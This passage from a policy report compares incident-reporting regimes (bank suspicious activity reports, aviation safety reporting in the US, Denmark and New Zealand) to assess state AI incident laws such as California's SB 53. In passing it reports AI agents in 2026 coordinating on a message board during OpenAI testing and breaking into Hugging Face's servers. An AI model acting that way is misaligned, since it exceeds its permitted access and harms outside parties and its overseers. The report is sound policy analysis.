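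With very low fines, the bank doesn't monitor transfers. With moderate fines, it monitors them and reports those that look suspicious. With high fines, it reports everything. For example, a transfer that looks innocent might have a 1% chance of being money laundering, and the government might have a 10% chance of proving it if it were. A report costs the bank $100. If the fine is $50,000, not reporting costs an expected $50, so the bank doesn't report the transfer. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting costs an expected $1,000, so the bank reports this customer and all others like him.

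If banks report every transfer, the government learns no more than if they reported none. It is worse off than if it had set no fines, because the banks have spent money on monitoring and paperwork that provide no information. Takáts calls the resulting pattern an "Information Laffer curve", in which prosecutions first increase and then fall back as fines rise.

The loss can be large well before banks report everything. Suppose an agency has the staff to check 500 reports, which it picks at random. If it receives 1,000 reports and 100 of them concern serious cases, it will find about 50 of those cases. If higher penalties bring in 5,000 reports, of which 110 are serious, it will find about 11, or 39 fewer, even though companies have reported ten more serious cases.

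Takáts proposes lower fines, a period in which banks with good reporting records face no fines, and a fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less useful. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government investigates more harmful crimes more thoroughly, which already increases the bank's risk of a fine.

The example assumes random checks, and an agency that can tell which reports matter will do much better. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls for ways to filter incident reports so that spurious ones don't swamp the useful ones. More detailed reports would also help. The final report under the EU's Code of Practice gives officials much more to sort by than California's four brief facts, which are closer to the bare signal in the model. Pressure on banks also does not always produce junk. Gara, Manaresi and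 colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

A flood of reports seems unlikely under today's state AI laws, which apply to few companies and define reportable events narrowly. It would be more likely under a trigger as broad as "unexpected behavior," because a developer's monitors could produce thousands of alarms that might qualify. Low reporting costs encourage a company to reveal what it would otherwise hide, but in Takáts's model they also encourage it to report everything. If reporting costs too little compared with monitoring, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report every transfer.

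### What the models leave out

In these models, companies never report simply because the law requires it. Some real managers do, and a clear legal duty can also settle an internal argument in favor of reporting. A sense of obligation may explain why OpenAI apparently reported the German wiki incident to the European Commission, but a company worried about a very large fine would have done the same.

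Reputational damage can matter far more than any of the state penalties, and it can either discourage or encourage reporting. Research cited by Laube and Böhme found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach, which is $210 million for a company worth $10 billion. Laws that force such announcements may also make managers more secretive about other things. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that share prices became more prone to crashes after US states adopted these laws, apparently because managers were withholding bad news. But the discovery of a cover-up can damage trust in a company more than the original event did. If it took a further 0.5% off the same company's value, the penalty for silence would rise from $1 million to $51 million, and the limit on reporting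 costs at a 10% chance of exposure would rise to about $5.7 million.

The simple condition also treats the chance of exposure as fixed, when it depends on how many people know. Suppose each employee who knows of an event has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. With five employees, the chance of exposure is about 10%. With 35, it is about 51%, which raises the limit under a $1 million penalty roughly tenfold. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore have the same effect as a much larger fine, but it could also lead managers to involve fewer employees in investigations.

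Angelucci and Han model employers and employees separately. They find that a penalty on the company directly affects whether employers write contracts that prevent wrongdoing, whereas a penalty on individuals affects employers only through wages. Economic models of AI are less complete. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates an AI market in which incidents occur at random, but it includes neither whistleblowers nor regulators who discover hidden failures during audits.

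For AI, the most serious omission may be errors of classification, in which a firm doesn't recognize that an event is reportable. Kaplow and Shavell allow inspectors to make mistakes, but assume that offenders know what they have done. Only in closing do they mention that some people may not realize their conduct is reportable, such as a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. As far as the public record shows, the OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board in May and June 2026 never weighed the consequences of reporting against the risk of exposure, because they did not think they had anything to report. A larger penalty might have led the company to train its staff better beforehand, but by late June the penalty could not have prompted a report.

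## What bank filing records show

US banks have reported suspicious customers for decades, and since 2022 they have also had to tell their regulators quickly about serious computer failures. They face much harsher consequences for failing to report than companies do under the state AI laws. Their filing records show how companies respond to a reporting law backed by examiners and large penalties.

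### Reporting a customer

Federal rules in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* require a bank to file a suspicious activity report on certain transactions of $5,000 or more, including attempted ones. The duty applies if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise criminal money
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering
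- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts

Banks must report abuse by insiders, whatever the amount involved, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

Deciding whether a transaction is unusual for a customer takes the most judgment. If a pensioner who receives $2,000 a month deposits $9,000 in cash, one bank might file a report and another might accept that the customer had sold a car.

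Banks file reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A bank has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect, it can take another 30 days to identify one. If the crime is ongoing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

The 30-day filing period starts when the bank finds the facts, even if it has not yet decided whether to file. If an analyst finds them on March 1 and a committee first discusses them on March 25, the report is still due on March 31. Illinois similarly counts its deadline for AI incidents from facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

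Nobody at a bank may tell a customer about a suspicious activity report, or reveal to outsiders that it exists, except to the authorities and in a few other cases. If a private litigant subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. Federal law also protects the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making the report, even if the rules did not require it. A bank therefore has little to fear from an innocent customer it reports, but it may have broken the law if it fails to report a guilty one.

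### Reporting the bank's own failures

In November 2021, three federal bank regulators adopted a rule on computer-security incidents. It is a closer parallel to AI risk notification than suspicious activity reports are, because those usually concern somebody else's conduct, whereas an AI developer has to report on itself. According to the summary in Justia's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation November 23, 2021* (2021), a bank must notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that a "notification incident" has occurred. Banks had to comply by May 1, 2022, according to a release from the FDIC (2021), one of the three regulators.

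A computer-security incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, as Alston & Bird's *Federal Bank Regulatory Agencies Release Final Rule to Require Notification* explains. It becomes a notification incident if it has materially disrupted the bank, or is reasonably likely to. The disruption may affect services to a material portion of customers, a business line whose failure would cause the bank large losses, or operations that matter to the country's financial stability. An outage that stops a third of customers from making payments would probably qualify, but a stolen laptop probably would not.

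The 36 hours run from the bank's own determination, so the bank partly controls when they start. Suppose payments fail at 9 a.m. on Monday and engineers suspect an attack by noon, but managers don't determine that the outage qualifies until 3 p.m. on Thursday. The notice is due at 3 a.m. on Saturday, almost five days after the failure. If managers took another week to decide, the deadline would move back a week. New York's RAISE Act would have the same weakness if its 72 hours started only when a company made a formal determination.

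The rule partly compensates by giving banks another source of information. A company that provides services to a bank, such as a cloud provider, must tell the bank as soon as possible about an incident that has materially affected the bank, or is reasonably likely to, for four hours or more.

Alston & Bird notes that the rule sets no format or content for a bank's notice. Notices are therefore quick to send but hard to compare. Banks send them to their regulators, not to FinCEN, so FinCEN's yearly counts don't include them.

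The 36-hour limit still applied in July 2026, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). By then, the regulators had promised to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours, but only in an unenforceable memo.

### Twice as many reports in seven years

Statistics on suspicious activity reports go back much further. The table gives their yearly totals from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), beside those for currency transaction reports, which banks and other businesses file on cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day.

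| Fiscal year | Suspicious activity reports | Currency transaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

These totals include casinos, money transmitters and other businesses. Banks alone filed over 975,000 suspicious activity reports in 2018, according to the GAO. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (Forvis Mazars, 2026) gives a figure of more than 2.193 million for banks, savings associations and credit unions in calendar year 2025, and 4.105 million for all filers. FinCEN's total for fiscal 2025 is higher, at 4.8 million. The two years start only three months apart, so the gap probably reflects a difference in counting.

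The ten largest filers sent about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. They averaged more than 200,000 each, or nearly 580 a day. If two or three of them changed the settings on their monitoring software, the national total could rise or fall noticeably without any change in crime.

Technical problems can distort the count too. On November 24, 2026, FinCEN granted relief to institutions that could not file through one of its data-transfer channels because of a service disruption. The next day, four banking regulators promised not to penalize them for the resulting reporting failures, according to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026). A drop in that month's filings would therefore be weak evidence of a change in money laundering.

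The totals also do not show whether reports were on time. The deadline depends on when the bank first detected the relevant facts, and an examiner would have to look for that date in the bank's files. Banks must keep supporting documents for five years and hand them over on request.

### What investigators do with the reports

Law enforcement agencies make a strong case that the reports are useful. FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2025 show that the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched the database in 94% of its cases. In 88.6% of the cases it opened, at least one filing concerned the main subject. The FBI found links to suspicious activity or currency reports in 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. For tax refund fraud, the IRS gives a figure of 99% for the 1,394 cases it investigated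 over three years.

A link between a suspect and a filing doesn't establish that the filing helped. Businesses send FinCEN more than 26 million of these two kinds of report a year, so many people who move a lot of money will have one on record whether or not investigators needed it. A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report. For IRS criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, that share was 11.7%. Suspicious activity reports accounted for 89.3% of those cases, or roughly one in ten of all IRS criminal investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that criticizes the Bank Secrecy Act, points out that the share starting from any bank filing has fallen for four years in a row. The reports may have become less useful, or the IRS may have found more cases by other means.

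Surveys of users are more favorable. GAO surveyed staff at six federal agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding ongoing cases. In FinCEN's own survey in fiscal 2025, 91% of respondents called the data valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity, but FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit what the survey can show. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) cites earlier GAO work that found FinCEN's surveys unreliable.

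A much less favorable figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. It studied more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports that banks filed in 2017 and found that only about 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute's members pay for the reporting and want less of it, so they have an interest in a low figure. The figure also leaves out cases where an investigator read a report without contacting the bank. Government users searched the data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and a search doesn't necessarily lead them to contact anyone. The 4% is therefore best treated as a minimum for the share of reports that are used, though it is consistent with the IRS evidence that most reports do not start a case.

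Banks rarely learn which of their reports were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that FinCEN and law enforcement agencies gave some feedback, but not regularly or broadly. FinCEN also lacked information about how agencies used the reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. Without feedback, a bank has little basis for deciding which kind of report to stop sending. Developers who file confidential AI incident reports could have the same problem unless officials tell them which reports were useful.

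These records don't measure how much crime the system prevents. A launderer who avoids banks because they file reports doesn't appear in the records, and may move the money some other way.

### The expensive part is looking

GAO studied eleven banks and credit unions of different sizes and estimated what each spent on suspicious activity reporting in 2018. The average cost per report ranged from $309 to $17,773. At the bank with the lowest average, most reports concerned customers who split cash deposits to stay below $10,000, and each took less than two hours to investigate and report. The bank with the highest average filed only two reports that year, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours.

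Completing and filing the form accounted for about 7% of the cost on average, while monitoring transactions and investigating alerts accounted for about 83%. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports.

Official estimates seem to miss much of this work. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to Update Methodology for Calculating Regulatory Burden of SARs* (2020), FinCEN calculated that all filers spent about $206 million and 5.4 million hours a year on investigating, evaluating and filing reports, and that banks bore 52% of the cost. Dividing the banks' share by the number of reports they filed in 2018 gives roughly $110 per report, about a third of what the lowest-spending of GAO's eleven banks spent per report.

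The cost figures are also some of the best evidence that a reporting regime changes what companies do internally. Banks employ people to examine alerts, and eight of the eleven in GAO's study used software to watch for suspicious activity. But besides reporting, banks must maintain internal controls, train staff, appoint a responsible officer and have someone independent test the program. Examiners then check the results, and in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 they cited about 23% of the banks they supervised each year for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. These records therefore don't show how much monitoring banks would do if they only had to report what they happened to notice.

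California's SB 53 has much weaker versions of these supports. The annual audits in Illinois will come closer to the banking system.

### Defensive filing

Banks complain that they file many reports to protect themselves from regulators rather than because they suspect a crime, which the industry calls defensive filing. The Bank Policy Institute blames examiners for pushing banks to investigate what it considers irrelevant matters. A former IRS investigator makes a related complaint in Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, recalling that many reports rested largely on cash activity and on transactions that had crossed a threshold.

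Banks have an incentive to file too many reports, and Takáts's "crying wolf" model predicts that they will. Their filings have doubled since 2018, which fits the model but also fits a rise in fraud or better detection software. Staff at the community bank with 7,000 alerts dropped 51 of the 60 cases they investigated, so they were still separating suspicious customers from ordinary ones. That is evidence against the extreme version, in which banks report indiscriminately, though companies that file hundreds of thousands of reports a year may behave differently. The Italian study by Gara and colleagues also suggests that pressure on banks can bring in useful reports.

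Banks can also protect themselves by dropping customers they might have to report. The GAO found that in 2016 branches near the US border with Mexico filed two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports, on average, as branches in other high-risk counties. An estimated 80% of banks in the border region had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. The closures may have cut off some criminals, but customers with lawful cash businesses could lose their accounts too.

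### TD Bank

Filing totals give little indication of how much banks fail to report. In the largest recent case, TD Bank pleaded guilty on October 10, 2024, to conspiring to launder money and to violating the Bank Secrecy Act. The Justice Department found that the bank's automated system had left about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored from 2018 to 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them bribed employees with gift cards.

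TD Bank did not volunteer this information. Investigators traced the launderers' money to the bank, and prosecutors later withheld full credit for cooperation because it had been slow to raise relevant concerns. The national total of reports kept rising throughout the period when TD's were missing, so FinCEN's yearly counts alone gave no reason to suspect a problem.

The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and regulators. FinCEN's share made up nearly all of the $1.3 billion in civil penalties the agency imposed in fiscal 2025. Regulators also capped the size of the bank's US retail business, which may cost it more than the fines.

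A penalty this large can make reporting worthwhile even when exposure is unlikely. If a firm expects a $3 billion penalty if its silence is exposed, a 1% chance of exposure makes reporting worthwhile as long as it costs less than about $30 million. With a $1 million penalty, California's maximum, that limit falls to about $10,000. Yet TD failed to report for years. It had saved money by not updating its monitoring, so it never detected many of the transactions it should have reported, and the threat of a huge penalty evidently did not lead its managers to look for them.

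### Regulators are easing the pressure

Changes in 2025 and 2026 have mostly aimed to reduce defensive filing. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a cash transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. They also said banks do not have to document every decision not to file. These statements removed two reasons for unnecessary paperwork without changing the regulation.

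In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering programs to let institutions concentrate on higher-risk activity, according to its fact sheet (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN acknowledges in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* explains that once a bank had established a proper program, regulators would generally reserve significant action for "significant or systemic failures." TD's failures would still qualify as systemic. The proposed limit on enforcement resembles Takáts's proposal for lower fines.

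The consulting firm K2 Integrity notes that the proposal does not change the reporting requirements themselves. The proposal was still not final on October 23, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

The ban on telling customers about a report also left banks worried that explaining a frozen payment might reveal one. On September 2, 2026, regulators issued a joint statement on what banks can tell customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026), the statement changed no legal requirement but signaled that banks should be more forthcoming. A bank can discuss the underlying activity as long as it doesn't disclose that it filed a report.

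### A vague trigger and a narrow one

Currency transaction reports provide a useful comparison because deciding whether to file one takes almost no judgment. If a customer deposits $10,001 in cash, the bank generally has to file. The eleven banks GAO studied spent between $3 and $12 on each report, which took about 19 minutes on average.

Most of the large cash transactions that banks report are lawful, and investigators ignore most of the reports. From fiscal 2014 through 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million currency reports filed in that period, though some agencies also have copies in their own systems. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. Had the Treasury adjusted it for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

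The vague trigger produces more useful reports. Among IRS investigations that began with a filing in fiscal 2025, almost ten times as many started from a suspicious activity report as from a currency report, although there were more than four times as many currency reports. A suspicious activity report, which reflects a judgment by someone at a bank that the transaction looked wrong, was therefore about 43 times as likely to start a case. This comparison is rough because a case can start from an earlier year's report, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

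People can also avoid a precise reporting threshold by staying below it, so it works better when backed by a vaguer duty. Officials from most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said criminals change their behavior to stay below $10,000. Banks can often catch them only because they must also report suspicious patterns of smaller deposits. From fiscal 2019 through 2023, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of this avoidance a year.

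For AI, the closest equivalent to the cash threshold is a duty to report whenever a model reaches a forbidden network. A developer could reduce its reports by forbidding fewer networks, so lawmakers would have to require the restrictions as well as the reports. They would also need to review the rule more often than the Treasury has reviewed its $10,000 limit, because what counts as alarming behavior in an AI model changes much faster than the value of a dollar.

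A vague trigger can lead to too many reports or too few, depending on what companies have to fear. When a banker is unsure whether a transaction is suspicious, legal protection and the threat of penalties both favor filing, so FinCEN receives too many reports. An AI developer that is unsure whether a deception "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe has more to fear from filing, which could invite an investigation, than from California's penalty, so Cal OES could receive almost no reports.

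## What changed when aviation reporting rules changed

Bank filings show how a long-established reporting system works, but they offer little to compare it with. Aviation authorities have changed their reporting rules on known dates, by adding duties or by adding or removing protection for people who report. Comparing the number of reports before and after those dates gives a better idea of what reporting rules do, although other things usually changed at the same time.

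### What operators and their staff must report

In the United States, the main duty falls on the aircraft's operator, usually an airline. Under Part 830 of the federal transportation rules (eCFR), an operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" after an accident or a listed serious incident. The list includes flight control failures, in-flight fires and collisions in the air. Identifying these events requires no estimate of future risk, unlike the deception trigger in the state AI laws. *Reports and statements to be filed* (eCFR) also requires a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident only if the NTSB asks for one.

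The American system goes well beyond notification. Operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the NTSB has its own investigators. Crashes are also hard to hide, so good compliance after a crash is weak evidence that companies would report events that outsiders can't see. The NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) added several events to the list that operators must report, so a count that spans 2010 combines two definitions of a reportable incident.

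The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers many more events and places the duty on individuals as well as companies. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* explains that a separate regulation lists these occurrences. Employees have 72 hours from when they become aware of an occurrence, and usually report to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the national authority, so the authority may hear about an event six days after an employee noticed it.

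After a report, the company must analyze the occurrence and correct any safety problem it finds. If it identifies a risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. The regulation also bars employers from penalizing staff for what they report, and generally bars governments from bringing proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only from a report. These protections do not cover willful misconduct or an extreme disregard of an obvious risk.

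The regulation took effect on November 15, 2015, and reports from Belgian air traffic controllers rose 62% from 2015 to 2016. In *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored*, their state-owned employer, skeyes, attributes the increase partly to the regulation's longer list of reportable events. A longer list can raise the count even if people are no more candid and flying is no more dangerous. The regulation's effect is also hard to isolate because skeyes credits its internal safety management system with a sharp rise in reports per flight. The figures count only reports, not repairs or accidents.

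### Immunity granted, then withdrawn

In 1968, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces US flying rules, began collecting reports of near midair collisions and promised immunity to people who sent them. It withdrew the promise after about a year. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), reports then "fell dramatically," and the FAA abandoned the program in 1971 because it received too few to learn from.

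The evidence that withdrawing immunity reduced reporting is thin. Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on 1979 congressional testimony by John Winant, the president of a business aviation association, who was then trying to save the immunity offered by a later program. Many pilots also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied, which gave them another reason to stop reporting. The FAA itself concluded that people's willingness to report depended significantly on whether it could keep them anonymous. The drop in reports was probably real, but nobody can say how much of it came from withdrawing immunity.

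### Why NASA receives the reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. United Airlines had earlier reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The crash helped persuade the FAA to start a new reporting program in April 1975. The FAA offered to waive discipline, but most aviation organizations opposed the program because they distrusted the agency.

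The FAA therefore asked NASA to act as an "honest broker." NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it could not suspend a pilot's license. In April 1976, NASA took over the program, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA still pays for it. Reporting is voluntary and open to pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others.

As Eisenbraun described the process, NASA staff first checked each report for crimes and accidents. They sent any report that described one to the Justice Department or the NTSB with the reporter's name attached. For other reports, an analyst could call the reporter for details before removing the name and any other identifying information. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours. It returned the slip with the reporter's name, which the reporter could later show to the FAA as proof of filing.

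The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient. That change explains the increase better than immunity does, because the FAA's program had already waived discipline in 1975. Eisenbraun, however, presents the increase as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical. Pilots' and controllers' organizations also agreed to recommend the new system to their members after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. Their support may have mattered as much as NASA's independence.

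NASA also tracked what happened to the information. Billings, who managed the project, recorded 1,464 reports in its first quarter. NASA issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards from these reports and received 108 responses. In 70 of them, the respondents said that action was under way. Later, two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had assigned them an altitude of 3,500 feet where the terrain made 4,800 feet the minimum safe altitude. One of them had asked at least three times before learning the minimum. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. Another bulletin led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet.

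These repairs can be traced to a report, so they are better evidence of a safety benefit than a rising count of reports. They don't show how many hazards the FAA would have found without NASA. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, said the agency already knew about most of the problems. In a 1979 evaluation, the system's advisory subcommittee praised the system highly but acknowledged that it had not yet caused significant changes in aviation organizations.

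### The limits of the immunity

At first, one report filed within five days protected everyone involved in the incident. Bond objected that this blocked enforcement. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the immunity. Bond also said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. These pilots could file to avoid punishment for the mistake itself, unlike banks, which file defensively to avoid being punished for not reporting.

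Supporters of the program replied that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters. In about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had lost its chance because it did not check with NASA within the required 45 days. Bond proposed ending the immunity altogether, but after a congressional hearing the FAA accepted a compromise.

Under the 1979 rules, immunity covered only the person who filed the report, and only if they filed within 10 days. The FAA could still investigate and record a violation, but it could not fine that person or suspend their license. People lost this protection if the FAA had found them in violation since the program began. Immunity still did not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

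The annual number of reports grew from more than 5,000 in the late 1970s to about 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Critics had warned that weaker immunity would reduce reporting. The system clearly survived the compromise on immunity, but so much changed in aviation over those two decades that the totals can't show whether the compromise discouraged some reports.

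A reporting system can also grow overall while receiving very few reports from some of the people who see the most. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5% of the reports in an early analysis of more than 14,000, but only 83 of the 2,568 that arrived in March 1996, or about 3%, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (1996). One month of data can't establish a trend or its cause.

### Denmark's 2001 reform

Danish controllers already had to report losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Many didn't, because some controllers had been prosecuted for their part in such incidents. In 2000, the head of their association explained this on national television. Parliament took up the problem and unanimously passed a new law in May 2001.

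Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, described the results in a paper in Hayhurst and Holloway's *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (2003). The law required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report incidents or face a fine. People who reported within 72 hours could not be punished for what they disclosed, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Officials who revealed a reporter's identity could be punished.

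Controllers sent Naviair 20 reports in the first 24 hours after the system opened on August 15, 2001. The later figures are less dramatic once one compares the same kinds of event:

| Reports | Change after the law | Already compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| All controllers' reports to Naviair | From 15 to 980 a year | Only losses of separation |
| Losses of separation | From about 15 to 40–50 a year | Yes |
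| Pilots' flight reports to the regulator | Up more than 75% | No |

The last row comes from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a government paper for an international conference. The increase to 980 is mostly due to a longer list of reportable events, and Nørbjerg warns against comparing that figure directly with the earlier total.

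The rise in reported losses of separation is the most useful evidence here for judging automatic notification. Controllers had the same duty to report them before and after the reform, yet reports roughly tripled. The duty alone was evidently not enough when reporting could lead to prosecution. However, the law introduced immunity and confidentiality at the same time as a fine for not reporting. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held extensive briefings and promised to investigate serious cases within 10 weeks. The threefold rise reflects all of these changes, and nobody can tell how much of it was due to immunity alone.

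The increase in reports more likely reflects greater willingness to report than greater danger. Controllers had openly described their fear of reporting, and for danger to explain the increase, they would have had to let aircraft get too close together about three times as often. Radar recordings could show which explanation is right, because they capture losses of separation whether or not anyone reports them. But Naviair used the recordings to investigate incidents that staff had reported, and Nørbjerg gives no independent count of all losses of separation.

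The kind of report matters as well as the number. Finland's transport regulator, Traficom, says in *Reporting culture* that people tend to begin by reporting other people's mistakes, and report their own organization's only after that organization has established fair treatment. An early surge could therefore be mostly complaints about others. Nørbjerg says that many reports in Denmark were self-incriminating, but does not give a number.

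Swedish controllers reported incidents without legal immunity. Prosecutors could use the reports and journalists could obtain them, but controllers still filed about 1,000 a year, only a small proportion of them about critical incidents. Sweden's air traffic was similar to Denmark's. In 2000, a television program angered controllers across the country by broadcasting a recording of a misunderstanding between a pilot and controllers. Reporting survived fairly well, probably because the system had already operated for more than 15 years. Legal immunity is therefore not essential if people trust the authorities not to punish them, though it may matter more in a country like Denmark, where prosecutions had already damaged that trust.

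### Repairs, but no measured fall in accidents

The Danish reports led to repairs. Soon after the system began, an airliner taking off from Milan hit a small jet that had entered the runway without permission. Danish authorities searched their new database and found 40 reports of aircraft or vehicles wrongly entering runways. Naviair set up a task force, which discovered confusing signs, poor lighting and faulty procedures at Danish airports and had them corrected as far as possible. The deaths in Milan also contributed to the repairs by prompting the search, but the reports gave the task force specific conditions to investigate.

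Neither Danish paper reports a change in accidents, and two years would have been far too short to detect one. The airspace handled about 550,000 instrument flights a year. At an assumed risk of one fatal accident per two million flights, there was a 58% chance of seeing no fatal accidents in two years even if the reform had no effect. Halving the risk would have raised that chance only to 76%, so an accident-free period would have been weak evidence about whether the reform reduced the risk.

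The same problem applies to AI catastrophes, so legislators would do better to count repairs prompted by reports and check whether similar events became less common. Counting repairs would be harder in California, where developers don't have to tell Cal OES what they fixed.

### From a controller to a company

Aviation immunity mostly protects individuals. Regulation 376/2014 defines a reporter as a natural person, and Denmark describes its system as non-punitive for "reporting individuals." According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a Danish controller who reports a serious mistake may still have to retrain or give up some duties, as long as the purpose is safety rather than punishment.

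Regulators have good reason to be less forgiving of companies than of air traffic controllers. A controller gains nothing by letting two aircraft come too close, so forgiving an honest mistake weakens deterrence very little. But an AI developer may save money by neglecting to isolate its test environments. If reporting also erased the penalty for that neglect, neglect would become cheaper, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts.

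Immunity from a regulator would also ease fewer of an AI developer's fears than an air traffic controller's. A controller worries mainly about prosecution and losing a license, both of which the state controls, while a developer also has commercial fears that are mostly outside a regulator's control. Confidentiality could ease some of those fears, but it is harder to provide because only a few companies train frontier models. In Denmark, a reporter could remain anonymous among more than 6,000 aviation license holders.

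Aviation laws also usually withdraw immunity once an accident has happened. If the state AI laws granted immunity with the same exception, it would cover little beyond the deception category. Immunity would be more useful alongside a new duty to report near misses, because companies would have less reason to hide them if regulators promised not to penalize honest reports.

In the Danish system, pilots and controllers often witness the same event, and both must report it. If a controller stays silent, a pilot may already have reported the event, and the controller gets immunity only by reporting it too. This arrangement is also hard to copy for AI, because a developer running an internal test usually has no outside witness. Hugging Face was such a witness in July 2026, but only after agents had broken into its servers.

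Individual protection could still help inside an AI company. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let testing continue in June 2026 might have hesitated to admit later that they had misjudged the alert. A Danish-style rule would stop their employer from punishing them for honestly reporting that mistake. California's whistleblower protections cover people who report a company's violations, not their own errors. With a Danish-style rule, managers would learn more, but they would still decide whether what they learned was reportable.

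New Zealand offers a closer model for companies. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an organization that reported a serious incident there also had to investigate it and, within 90 days, explain the causes and what it had done to prevent a recurrence. The authorities could not use the information to prosecute unless someone had supplied false information or caused "unnecessary danger."

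New Zealand's regulator nevertheless believed that many people hesitated to report, because other sections of the country's aviation law still made careless mistakes an offense. An AI developer could hesitate for the same reason. For example, immunity limited to penalties under SB 53 would not have prevented California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

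## Studies with comparison groups

Danish air traffic controllers reported more incidents after the 2001 reform, but nobody knows how many they would have reported without it. Researchers can estimate this if they have a comparison group, a set of similar companies or places that the new rule did not cover. Any change in that group would probably have happened in the covered group even without the rule.

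The best studies with comparison groups concern pollution, workplace safety and stolen personal data. They differ in who received the information and whether anybody checked it. Both differences matter for AI because, under SB 53, a company sends its own account of an incident to a state office that keeps it confidential.

### Better reports to the same regulator

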